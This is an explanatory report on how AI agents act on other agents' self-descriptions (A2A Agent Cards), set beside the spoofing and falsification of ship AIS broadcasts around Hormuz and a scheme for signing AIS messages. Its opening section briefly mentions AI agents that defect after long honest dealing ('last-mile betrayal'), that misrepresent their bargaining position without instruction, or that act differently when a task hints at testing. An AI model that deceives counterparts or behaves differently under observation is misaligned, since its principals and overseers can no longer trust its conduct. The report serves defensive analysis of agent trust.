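# AI agents acting on other agents' unverified self-declarations

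## What agents claim about themselves and how a claim can be false

An AI agent can now find another agent on the internet, read that agent's description of itself and hand it a task without a person reviewing the choice. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025, sets out how agents do this, and *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the steps. A user gives a task and one or more web addresses to an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents and decides which results to use. The orchestrator fetches an Agent Card from each address, a file in which the agent there describes its own name, provider and skills. The card's free text goes into the orchestrator's language model, and the model's output determines whether that agent gets the work. Unless the address came from a curated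 directory, all the information the orchestrator has about the agent at that point came from the agent itself. The A2A specification offers no guidance on whether to trust a card, beyond checking its format.

Meetings of this kind are still uncommon. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid public cards, though such a search misses agents on private networks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately in mid-2026, but they expect this to change as firms' partners, customers and suppliers deploy their own agents.

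Reid and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a large language model plus software that lets it run a loop in which it plans a step, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. The agent acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. When two agents interact, the declaring agent makes a claim and the relying agent acts on it. In the A2A case, the stranger declares and the orchestrator relies, but the roles swap when the orchestrator introduces itself and asks for access to something.

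Ships have acted on unverified self-declarations for much longer. Since 2002, international rules have required large ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and voyage details by radio. AIS does not authenticate the sender, and other ships take the broadcasts into account when they steer.

### Identity, capability and intent

A self-declaration is a statement an agent makes about its own identity, capability or intent, which others may act on.

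Identity covers who the agent is and who runs it. A ship broadcasts its name and a nine-digit number whose first three digits stand for a country. An Agent Card gives the agent's name and, optionally, the organisation that provides the agent.

Capability is what the agent can do. For a ship, this includes its type, length and draught (the depth of its hull below the water). Draught determines where the ship can go and at what state of the tide. For an AI agent, capability is mostly the card's list of skills, each described in ordinary language.

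Intent is what the agent will do. Ships broadcast a destination and an estimated time of arrival. Near a port, an officer on another ship may use these to help judge whether to follow or overtake, according to *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal now before the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee. An AI agent declares intent when it promises to hold a price for an hour or to delete a file when a job ends. None of the 14 fields in version 1.0 of the Agent Card is for intent, so agents make these promises in free text or in conversation.

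Each kind of claim needs different evidence. A relying agent can check identity against something that only the real agent possesses, and it can test capability. Claims about intent are harder to check because the event that would prove them true or false has not happened yet. A good record is only limited evidence of intent. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent deals honestly over many exchanges and then defects when the stakes are highest.

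### Signatures, certificates and credentials

*Who's really calling?* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, compares an Agent Card to a business card, on which anyone can print the word "doctor". The company's remedy begins with a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that anyone with the matching public key can verify.

The two keys are large numbers that a program generates as a pair. The owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a card, the owner's software writes it in a fixed form, so that spacing and the order of entries cannot vary, then computes the signature from that text and the secret key. The receiver's software checks the signature against the text and the public key. If a single character changes after signing, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one, so a signature that passes must come from someone who holds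 the secret key.

The signer could still be anybody. A fraudster can easily generate a pair of keys and sign a card that reads "Payment Processor". A certificate guards against this because it is an issuer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named holder. To check the certificate, the receiver needs the issuer's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from another issuer, and so on up a chain. The chain has to end at an issuer that the receiver's owner has already chosen to trust. In Red Hat's scheme, the signature includes the whole chain of certificates, so a receiver with a list of trusted issuers can check the signature and the chain using only the card and that list.

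Issuers can vouch for more than keys. A credential is an issuer's signed statement that something is true of the holder, much like a driving licence. The holder presents it and a verifier checks the signature. In May 2025 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a family of standards that includes a general format for such credentials (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*). *AgentDID* (2026) proposes applying credentials to AI agents, with a qualified issuer checking an agent's claim before signing it. Its sample credential gives an agent's overall score on AgentBench, a set of test tasks for AI agents, as 0.785 out of 1, with 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for working with an operating system. A relying agent that verifies this credential learns that the issuer vouches for those scores, but not whether the issuer ran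 the test properly or whether 0.68 on AgentBench's tasks is good enough for the job in hand.

Authentication means verifying who sent a message and that nobody altered it. It does not show that the content is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) warns: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the same point about Agent Cards, where a legitimate publisher can correctly sign a deceptive list of skills. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that calls Agent Cards "fundamentally self-claims", concludes that directories of agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, make claims transparent and lasting but leave the problem of accuracy unsolved.

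### Four ways for a claim to be false

Suppose a translation company runs an agent whose card advertises German contract translation with an error rate below one percent. An orchestrator that needs a German contract translated reads the card. The table shows four ways the claim could be false, and whether a perfect signature (one that nobody can forge, made with a key that nobody has stolen) would prevent each one.

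| What went wrong | In the case of the translation agent | Would a perfect signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else sent the claim | A fraudster publishes a card in the company's name that leads to the fraudster's own server | Yes, if the orchestrator insists on a signature and knows which key is the company's |
| The true sender lies | The company never measured its error rate and invented the figure | No: the company signs the invented figure with its own key |
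| The sender is honest but its own data are corrupted | A faulty test gave the company a wrong figure, which it published in good faith | No: the signature protects the wrong figure from alteration |
| The claim was true and is out of date | The company measured the rate correctly, then switched to a cheaper model and left the card as it was | No, although an expiry date in the signed text limits how long the old claim can circulate |

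Spoofing is the general word for making a receiver accept false data as genuine, whether about the sender or the content. Global Fishing Watch, which monitors shipping, found a clear case of someone else sending the claim. In *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, it reported believable AIS tracks for vessels that did not appear to be broadcasting at all, which it first noticed among sailing boats. If every boat had its own key and every receiver required a signature, an outsider could not have produced those tracks.

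An agent can be both an impostor and a liar, although the table separates the two. *Data Quality Assessment for Maritime Situation Awareness* (Iphar, Napoli and Ray, 2015) distinguishes falsification by a ship's own crew from spoofing by outsiders, and classes the case of the Iranian ship *Millionnaire* as crew falsification. The *Millionnaire* took the identity of a Syrian ship, the *Lady Rasha*, to trade with Syria under embargo, and for a time two ships declared themselves the *Lady Rasha*, one in the Mediterranean and one in the Indian Ocean. The crew lied about their own ship, but receivers were also getting messages from someone other than the *Lady Rasha*. Requiring a signature tied to the real ship's key would have exposed the lie, assuming the real ship's owners did not share the key. Signatures can therefore expose lies about identity, but not lies about capability or intent, which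 a sender tells under its own name.

The word "lying" also needs care when applied to AI agents, because the liar is often a person, the operator who wrote the card. But Reid and colleagues also describe agents that misrepresent their bargaining position without being told to by their principals. In both cases the false statement comes from the true sender, and the signature is valid.

An attacker can also corrupt the data. Iphar and colleagues describe how a false satellite-navigation signal can mislead a ship's receiver about the ship's position. The crew then broadcasts the wrong position in good faith, and would sign it too if AIS had signatures. Red Hat describes a similar attack on software, in which an intruder alters an Agent Card inside a company's build system before the program that serves the card has signed it. The check on the running program still passes because the program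 is genuine. Red Hat is exploring an additional signature at build time to catch this.

Bad data often arises without an attacker. Iphar and colleagues cite a 2007 study of AIS in which 47 percent of ships reported a length that disagreed with the available databases, and 2 percent had an impossible identity number, in some cases apparently a manufacturer's default left in place. At least 30 percent had the wrong navigation status, such as "sailing" at a speed that did not fit. Some of these statuses were probably correct until the ship stopped and nobody changed the setting. Another ship gave its destination as Fos-sur-Mer, the French port it seemed to have just left. The rates are old, but the same kinds of error are likely wherever people fill in fields by hand and nobody checks them.

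The usual defence against outdated claims is to record when they expire. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a directory that stores each agent's expiry date and status, and a search service that drops expired or revoked agents before returning candidates. This depends on somebody reporting the change. If the translation company swaps its model and tells no one, its agent stays in the results until the expiry date.

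A true claim can also mislead if the receiver interprets it differently from the sender. According to the proposal to the Maritime Safety Committee, only 37 percent of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam used the port's standard code as their destination, and the rest used more than 30 other forms. Many of those other entries were presumably true, but software might not match them to Rotterdam. Reid and colleagues expect the same problem between different companies' AI agents, where a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.

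### Why systems rely on self-reports

A relying agent can catch false claims that pass a signature check only by using information that the declaring agent did not supply. Air traffic control has the most settled vocabulary for this. Cooperative information depends on the target taking part, usually by carrying a radio device that answers or broadcasts. This report uses "independent observation" for information that does not require the target to take part, such as when a radar sends out a pulse and times the echo from the aircraft's body.

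SKYbrary's *Surveillance*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, distinguishes surveillance systems by whether the aircraft must carry equipment and who calculates its position. Primary radar uses echoes, so the aircraft needs no equipment and the ground station calculates the position. Secondary radar needs a reply from a device on board, but the ground station still calculates the position. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aviation counterpart of AIS, the aircraft calculates its own position and broadcasts it. The eATM Portal's *Solution #114 — Cooperative Surveillance ADS-B / WAM*, a European air traffic page, classes this as "cooperative dependent". According to SKYbrary, if controllers have only ADS-B, an error in the onboard equipment can make it hard for them to establish where the aircraft is, and it is technically possible to create an aircraft that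 does not exist.

Authorities adopted ADS-B anyway, largely because it is cheap. *ADS-B: The future of air traffic control* (General Aviation News, 2006) reported that the US radar network cost about $150 million a year to maintain and would cost $2.5 billion to upgrade, while ADS-B was estimated to cost $1 billion to build and $30 million a year to run. ADS-B also covers places where radar is impractical, such as mountains and the Gulf of Mexico, according to Flying's *There's No Free Lunch*. The plan described in that article would remove about half of the radars and keep the others as backup, so air traffic control would not depend entirely on aircraft's self-reports.

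Relying parties also use self-reports because they can supply information that other evidence lacks. A radar echo shows a ship's position but not its name or destination, so a relying party that wants those has to ask. Self-reports are therefore best used alongside other evidence. Even the proposal to make AIS destinations more reliable includes a reminder that mariners should not rely too heavily on AIS for critical decisions.

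For AI agents, the counterpart of radar is a test. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, cites work on agents' use of tools for the principle that an evaluator should measure capability under conditions like those of the real task, not infer it from the agent's description of itself. Reading a card takes one request, while testing an unfamiliar agent means preparing sample tasks, running the agent on them, scoring the answers, and repeating this whenever the model behind the agent may have changed. Even the researchers who collected the 310 public cards judged them on their text alone, labelling 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. A "benign" label means only that the wording raised no alarm, since nobody checked whether the agents could do what their cards listed.

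A test of an AI agent is also closer to secondary radar than to primary radar, because it depends on the agent's answer, and the agent may answer differently when something in the task suggests it is a test. One way to check for this, listed by Reid and colleagues, is to give an agent the same task several times, vary only whether the instructions mention monitoring, and compare what the agent does.

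## How ships broadcast their identity and position, and how those broadcasts have been falsified

Researchers can often use satellite photographs to compare a ship's AIS broadcast with its actual position. Some of the false broadcasts they have found came from honest crews whose satellite-navigation data was corrupted, some from operators hiding a trade, and some from people nobody has identified.

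### What a ship broadcasts

A large ship's AIS unit sends a short message about where the ship is, and a longer one about what it is and where it is going. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center publishes the layout of both. The short message goes out every 2 to 10 seconds under way, depending on the ship's speed, and every three minutes at anchor. The longer one goes out every six minutes. A receiver therefore often plots a ship several times before receiving its name, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's guide *How the automatic identification system works*.

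The table shows where the values come from. GNSS, short for global navigation satellite systems, covers GPS and its counterparts in other countries.

| What the ship broadcasts | Where the value comes from | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and course over the ground | The GNSS receiver, nearly always GPS | Every 2–10 seconds under way |
| Heading and rate of turn | The ship's compass and turn indicator | Every 2–10 seconds under way |
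| Navigational status, such as "at anchor" | The crew's choice from a list | Every 2–10 seconds under way |
| Radio identity number (MMSI) | A setting in the unit | In every message |
| Name, call sign, IMO number, type, length and beam | Settings in the unit | Every 6 minutes |
| Draught, destination and estimated time of arrival | The crew's typing | Every 6 minutes |

The AIS unit writes latitude in steps of one ten-thousandth of a minute, or about 18 centimetres. The position can still be wrong, because the unit passes on whatever the GNSS receiver supplies. A one-bit flag indicates whether the position is accurate to within ten metres, based on the same receiver's estimate of its own error. If the ship's main receiver is not connected, the AIS unit uses its own GPS receiver, which depends on the same satellites.

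The Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) is a nine-digit number that includes a country code, so it usually changes when a ship moves to another country's register. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays with a ship for its working life. A password protects these settings, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG AIS Encoding Guide* tells mariners to know it because they need it to amend the data. The password therefore guards against accidental changes but doesn't stop an operator who wants to broadcast a different name.

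The destination field holds 20 characters of free text, and crews sometimes use it for other messages. In 2026 some crews in the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, entered messages such as CHINA OWNER&CREW, according to *The List*, an analysis by the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global.

None of this comes with proof of who sent it. The 168-bit position report has no field for a signature, though 19 bits help ships take turns on the radio channel and three are spare. Space on the radio channels is also limited. AIS uses two channels with 2,250 time slots a minute on each, and a ship that reports every two seconds takes up 30 slots a minute. A receiver can check a message's structure, and if the structure is right, the ship appears on the screen regardless of who sent the message.

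A receiver could not just ignore unfamiliar ships either. S&P Global (2025), which keeps a large database of ships, found 573,123 distinct identity numbers in 30 days of AIS data. Of these, 17 percent matched a ship in the database, 11 percent did not belong to ships, and 72 percent were unmatched. Many of the unmatched numbers appeared to come from fishing boats, yachts and pleasure craft, which do not necessarily qualify for an IMO number, so a missing match usually has an innocent explanation. But some declared dimensions above 200 metres, and a missing match is much harder to explain for a ship of that size.

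Nearby ships and shore stations receive AIS radio signals directly, and Global Fishing Watch puts the typical range of a shore antenna at 60 miles at most. Everyone else, including oil traders, insurers and journalists, sees the data on websites that pool what many shore antennas and satellites receive. AMSA warns that some of these sites rely on contributors whose receivers may be uncertified and inaccurate. A false ship can therefore appear on a public map without any radio transmission. Global Fishing Watch traced the false sailing boats mentioned earlier to a website that ran simulated races. Somebody had fed the boats' simulated positions into a public AIS site, so sailors in the Atlantic would not have seen them on their own equipment.

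### Honest ships with false positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. Skuld's *AIS spoofing and jamming in the Persian Gulf* (2025), a marine insurer's guidance for shipowners, distinguishes jamming from GNSS spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver cannot find a position. GNSS spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver reports the wrong place or time.

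The difference matters for other ships. A unit without a position can broadcast a longitude of 181 degrees, which does not exist and means "not available". A ship with a spoofed receiver broadcasts a false position in the normal format, under its true name, and nothing in the message warns anyone. (News reports often use "jamming" for both.)

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the effect in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*. An experienced crew soon notices that its own displayed position is wrong, for instance because the screen shows the ship circling on land, and can steer by radar and landmarks. The greater danger is that other ships plot the false position. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and 130 to 150 ships normally pass through it each day. A captain who sees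 hundreds of ships circling in the wrong places can no longer tell from the chart where they are or what they are about to do. Radar still shows the hulls, but someone has to match each echo to a ship's name.

Ships are easy to fool partly because their equipment is old. Humphreys estimates that many receivers are about 15 years out of date. Some use only GPS on a single frequency, while an ordinary smartphone uses four satellite systems. A crew could bring a tablet with a better chip, but an insurer might refuse to pay for a collision if the crew had relied on an unapproved device.

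Interference spread around the strait in June 2025, when Israel and Iran began firing missiles at each other. Skuld reported that from mid-2025 ships falsely appeared to have called at ports in sanctioned jurisdictions. Banks, insurers and regulators may question such a ship about a visit it never made, and Skuld warns that cargo and payments may be delayed. A false broadcast can therefore harm an honest ship that sends it, as well as those who believe it.

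On 5 February 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advisories to merchant ships in the region, noted that ships in the strait were again reporting higher levels of interference. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within two weeks, thousands of vessels had experienced interference, according to Scientific American, and screens showed supertankers circling over dry land, cargo ships crossing airports and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant.

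*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports more than 600 disruption events in the 24 hours to 10 March. That day the tracking website MarineTraffic noticed a new pattern off the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Ships falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait, and their tracks did not match the headings they were broadcasting. These false tracks are more troublesome than circles on land because they look like plausible voyages. The energy data firm Kpler began filtering out false crossings of the strait and false port calls.

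On 15 March JMIC reported several hundred ships with abnormal positions. It looked for commercial ships of more than 1,000 gross tons that seemed to move faster than 30 knots, a speed few cargo ships reach. That test detects sudden jumps but would miss a false position that stayed still or moved slowly, so the true number was probably higher.

By 12 April JMIC was describing the interference as sporadic and localised, and AIS in the Gulf as consistently better since mid-March. The interference increased again in May. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) described about 120 ships appearing in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, all apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots without getting anywhere. About a dozen more, near the border between Oman and the UAE, showed speeds over 100 knots, close to the highest an AIS message can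 express.

In early August, JMIC found consistent interference across the strait, the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. It found little change in the Gulf in late September but reported an increase there on 12 November. Five days later, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

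These figures measure different things. The 600 in March were events, the several hundred were ships that passed a speed test, and the 1,000 in November is a daily maximum. JMIC's descriptions are a better guide to the trend. It described the problem as severe in March, milder in April, persistent through the summer and worse again in November.

More than one party was probably responsible. Humphreys was "quite certain" in March that Iran was doing the spoofing. Mark Douglas, an analyst at the ship-tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence, said of the May episode that the UAE and other Gulf states had likely switched on electronic defences after Iranian missile and drone attacks, and that ships' AIS data "got caught in the crossfire". These are expert judgements about different weeks.

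### The *Front Eagle* collision

Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, during the first of these episodes, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the UAE coast near the strait. The *Front Eagle* was carrying about two million barrels of crude oil, and the *Adalynn* was empty. Both caught fire, and the UAE coast guard evacuated the *Adalynn*'s 24 crew members.

Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz* reported that interference had affected the *Front Eagle*'s AIS on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision, and that a British naval reporting centre had warned ships of an increase in interference on 16 June. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* adds that GPS interference was active nearby at the time of the collision.

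Frontline, which owns the *Front Eagle*, nevertheless called the collision "a navigational incident" unrelated to the regional conflict and said that a full investigation would follow. Elimam and El Dahan reported in *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* that the UAE's energy ministry cited preliminary information that one ship had probably misjudged its navigation. The ministry drew no link with the interference. JMIC also attributed the collision to navigational error.

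Richard Smale, a former deck officer who manages ship tracking at Lloyd's List Intelligence, gave the most detailed account of how this could have happened. The *Front Eagle*, heading south at about 12 knots, was catching up with the *Adalynn*, which was moving at about five. It looked like an ordinary overtaking until the *Adalynn* turned to port, which the *Front Eagle*'s officers may not have noticed. The *Front Eagle* then turned to starboard, apparently to avoid a collision, but this put it in the *Adalynn*'s path. Smale said that at such short range officers rely mainly on radar and their own eyes, with AIS as a secondary aid.

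Inside GNSS argues that interference "unquestionably played a role", though nobody had determined how large that role was. It suggests that because modern autopilots follow GPS, a false position could have contributed to one or both of the fatal turns, and that a crew with faulty navigation data has more to cope with at night. This is possible, but the article offers no evidence from either ship's equipment, and it concedes that two ships can also collide when each turns to avoid the other. The video it cites of the ships' tracks is weak evidence because the tracks are AIS data from an area with interference.

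No final investigation report appears to be public. The collision is poor evidence that false AIS positions cause accidents until investigators establish what the two crews saw on their screens and whether they acted on it.

Inside GNSS describes a stronger candidate, the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. A shipping executive at Pole Star Global and the maritime analysis firm Windward both attributed the grounding to GPS interference. If they are right, the *MSC Antonia* had wrong information about its own position, and no other ship's declaration was involved.

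### False port calls at Khor al Zubair

At the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair, the false positions seem to benefit the ships that broadcast them. In *Stats Snacks*, Huesmann (2026), chief analyst of the International Union of Marine Insurance, counts more than 900 falsified voyages to the port between January 2025 and July 2026. On AIS, each tanker appears to sail in normally and load there, while the real ship is somewhere else.

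The presumed motive is to disguise Iranian oil. According to Huesmann, smugglers blend Iranian crude with Iraqi oil and export it under Iraqi paperwork, a trade over which the US Treasury has repeatedly imposed sanctions. A recorded call at an Iraqi port makes such a cargo appear to come from Iraq.

The table sets out Huesmann's figures. The last column is a calculation from the other two.

| Period | False calls per month | False share of all reported calls | Implied real calls per month |
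|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to February 2026 | 45–78 | About 45% | About 55–95 |
| March 2026 | 6 | More than half | 5 at most |
| April to July 2026 | 20–26 | More than half, rising to 57% | About 15–25 |

There were far fewer false calls than before the war, but genuine traffic had fallen even more, so the false share rose. A filter that screened ships by their AIS history would have been wrong about slightly under half of the port's calls in 2025 and about most of them in mid-2026, even if the smugglers had not improved their methods.

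Huesmann attributes the drop to six in March to a lack of other ships to hide among, after Iran declared the strait closed and tanker traffic nearly stopped. A shortage of Iranian oil is a less likely reason, since Iran's crude exports continued in the first months of the war, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report. But tankers could also have switched AIS off, as many captains in the region were doing to avoid attack, which would have kept them out of the count of false calls.

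Huesmann does not explain how each call was classified. In similar published cases, analysts check whether satellite images taken at the same moment show a ship at the position broadcast over AIS. Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth used this method on four tankers that broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

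According to Huesmann, Windward and other intelligence firms have tied some of the false calls at Khor al Zubair to sanctioned tankers. Huesmann warns insurers that "a port call in the data is no longer evidence of a port call," but does not name any of the ships, or any bank, buyer or insurer that accepted a false call as real, so it is unknown how many people the scheme fooled.

### The tanker that became the *Danube*

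One tanker's voyage in early 2026 shows how an operator can combine a false position with a new name. Douglas reconstructed the voyage for Starboard in *DANUBE*, using AIS data and satellite radar images.

On 2 February 2026 the United States sanctioned the *Ocean Guardian*, a 180-metre tanker. Its UAE-based operator had used it and a sister tanker for at least 30 shipments from Iran in 2025. The *Ocean Guardian* entered the Gulf on 3 February, apparently empty, since its declared draught had just fallen. A radar image on 4 February confirmed that its AIS position was false. From 5 February to 12 March, AIS showed the ship stationary in the northern Gulf, while radar images showed it elsewhere.

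On 20 February, with the ship still supposedly at rest, its broadcast name changed to *Danube* and its flag from Panama to Guinea. On 12 and 13 March, its declared draught increased from 7.5 to 10.5 metres. A ship sits three metres deeper only if it has taken on a lot of weight, but the *Danube*'s AIS track never showed it alongside anything that could have loaded it. The ship left the anchorage on 13 March and entered the strait the next day.

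The crew, or whoever entered the voyage data, revealed the loading by updating the draught. The draught field is no more secure than the position field, and the operator could have left it unchanged, so analysts cannot count on such mistakes.

The new name was less clearly a lie. Owners can legally rename and reflag ships, and this one would have needed another flag anyway because Panama's policy is to strike sanctioned ships from its register. The IMO number stayed the same, which let Starboard connect the two names, but anyone who searched only for the name *Ocean Guardian* would have lost the ship. Douglas calls the voyage consistent with the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry sanctioned oil. The operator is therefore the obvious suspect for the false position, though Douglas doesn't identify an individual responsible or a buyer who was deceived.

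Other operators claim a flag they have no right to fly. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British naval centre, recorded 39 full passages of the strait in the week to 7 August. It marked five ships' flags as false: Senegal, Mali, Madagascar, Nicaragua and the Comoros. According to gCaptain, some tankers carrying Iranian oil before the war took the identities of ships that had already been sent for scrap.

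### Ships that do not exist

Some of the ship names seen on AIS near Hormuz in 2026 did not belong to real ships. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS 'trolling' in the Strait of Hormuz* lists the supposedly American *Jersey Devil 404*, along with *Opium Cargo* and *Dead Wallet Crew*, many of which followed erratic and plainly false tracks. Arsenio Longo, founder of the maritime intelligence platform Huax, distinguished real ships with provocative text in their name or destination fields from "synthetic contacts", which match no verifiable vessel. He had seen no credible claim about who was behind either.

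These names took time to investigate, though they probably misled nobody and did nothing obvious to hide a cargo. Navies, shipping companies and intelligence services all watch the strait, and Longo pointed out that somebody has to check and explain every anomaly.

A more plausible invented ship appeared on Sunday 22 November 2026. Its broadcasts identified it as the *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker", a very large Iranian crude carrier leaving the Gulf. By Monday it seemed to have passed the US naval blockade of Iranian ports, which would have been the first such escape since Washington reimposed the blockade in July.

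gCaptain reported that the ship had no IMO number and no recorded earlier voyages, and that Starboard, Kpler and several other tracking services had no record of it. MarineTraffic, which had displayed the ship, concluded that the signal was spoofed. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, adds that satellite images showed no ship making the voyage and that the call sign belonged to the *Stolt Bobcat*, a chemical tanker then in Tarragona, Spain. gCaptain gives the ship's destination as Zhoushan, China, whereas FleetLeaks says the destination field read "OIL TERMINAL", which software had matched to a terminal in Nigeria.

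Analysts suggested to Bloomberg that Tehran might be showing how easily it could confuse those who monitor the oil trade. Nobody has established who sent the signal, and Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The false ship appeared on public maps and in the news, but specialists doubted it almost at once, and neither report describes a ship or a navy acting on it. An invented tanker is fairly easy to expose because a real one of that size leaves years of records. An invented small boat would have been harder to rule out because many real ones are missing from the databases.

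### Warships that were somewhere else

In 2020 and 2021, someone faked AIS tracks for real warships. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that AIS had shown nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres in February 2021, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst for Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, studied the messages behind those tracks and found a pattern that genuine broadcasts lacked. A search of a worldwide AIS database found the same pattern in tracks attributed to nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

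Bergman then compared 15 of them, from seven countries, with satellite images. Wherever a track had been flagged as false from the pattern, the image showed no such ship. When the same vessels were broadcasting normally, the images showed them at their broadcast positions. For example, AIS put the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland on 17 September 2020, but a satellite image from that day shows none of the six. The pattern is the only evidence for the remaining vessels, which number more than 80.

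How the tracks got into the data is uncertain, and Global Fishing Watch did not claim to know. Only shore stations reported them, never satellites, and one false position near Kiel, Germany, came from a receiver in Gdynia, Poland, more than 300 miles away and far outside normal range. Both facts suggest that somebody inserted the positions directly into the data network without broadcasting them by radio, much as with the simulated sailing races. But other false positions came from nearby receivers and from several different stations. Global Fishing Watch judged that the tracks did not directly endanger ships at sea. The risk was that they would mislead people who used the pooled data.

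The culprit is unknown too. Engadget reported that analysts saw signs of a single perpetrator, possibly Russia. Many of the tracks showed ships of NATO (the Western military alliance) or its allies entering waters that Russia holds or claims, which might support a Russian claim of Western aggression. But two tracks from June 2021 showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. Global Fishing Watch did not settle on a motive but suggested that someone might have been testing the technique or trying to spread distrust.

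The most dangerous case involved the British destroyer HMS *Defender*. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed it sailing from Odessa to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it still docked in Odessa. On 23 June the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship was broadcasting AIS at the time. If it had turned AIS off, as warships may, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively, and there would have been no genuine track to compare it with.

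## Signing a broadcast so that receivers can verify the sender

The invented tanker *Khat Shekan* could appear on public maps because nothing in an AIS message proves who sent it. The General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland (GLA), which run those countries' lighthouses and buoys, have developed a way to add digital signatures to AIS without replacing existing equipment. They have tested it at sea, but ships do not yet use it.

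### Why broadcasts are hard to authenticate

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers exchange several messages before the customer logs in. The bank's server sends its certificate and signs data that includes a random number the browser has just chosen. This shows that the server holds the secret key and is not replaying an old recording. The computers also agree on a shared secret, which lets them protect their later messages with short codes that take little computing. If part of a message goes missing, the sender resends it.

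A ship's broadcast has no such opening exchange, because the sender does not know who is listening and the listeners do not reply. A shared secret would not work either, as Wimpenny, Lázaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication*, because every receiver would need the secret to check messages and could then use it to forge them.

Broadcasts also get lost. AIS has no error-correcting code, and a nearby station can drown out a distant one that is using the same time slot. Signing messages in batches to save space is therefore risky, because a receiver that missed one message in a batch of ten could not check the other nine.

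Any new scheme must also work with the AIS units that ships already carry. Wimpenny and colleagues discuss a 2020 proposal by Gary Kessler to append the signature to the AIS message in the same transmission. Kessler expected older receivers to ignore the extra bits, but Wimpenny and colleagues think some might discard the whole transmission as corrupt, in which case ships with those receivers would not see the message.

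The tightest constraint is space. AIS sends 9,600 bits a second, so each of a channel's 2,250 slots a minute has room for:

9,600 × 60 ÷ 2,250 = 256 bits

The GLA chose a signature method called ECDSA partly because its signatures are small, at 512 bits. Even so, one signature fills two slots before any overhead. It also needs a label of about 64 bits to show which message it belongs to, which pushes it into a third slot. A position report that now takes one slot would therefore take at least four with its signature.

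Signing would increase the slots needed by a ship that reports every two seconds from 30 to 120 a minute. The two AIS channels together have 4,500 slots a minute, enough for 150 such ships without signatures but only 37 with them. Real channels can serve more ships because slower ships report less often and distant ships can share a slot, but each ship would still use about four times as much capacity with signing.

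The GLA's first version sent its signatures over the AIS channels. It worked in live trials, but the extra load made it practical for only a small share of messages.

### A signature on a second channel

The current version uses the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a newer maritime radio system that includes AIS and adds higher-capacity channels. A single slot on its widest ship-to-shore channel can carry a message of up to 5,584 bits, about ten times the length of a signature. Wimpenny, Šafář and colleagues calculated in *Securing the Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2021) that VDES has enough bandwidth to sign all AIS messages routinely.

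The sender broadcasts an ordinary AIS message. Immediately afterwards, it uses a VDES channel to send a second message containing its radio identity number, the time of the first message and the signature. An old AIS receiver picks up only the first message and displays it as usual. A receiver with the new software uses the identity number and the time to match the two messages, then checks the signature with the sender's public key.

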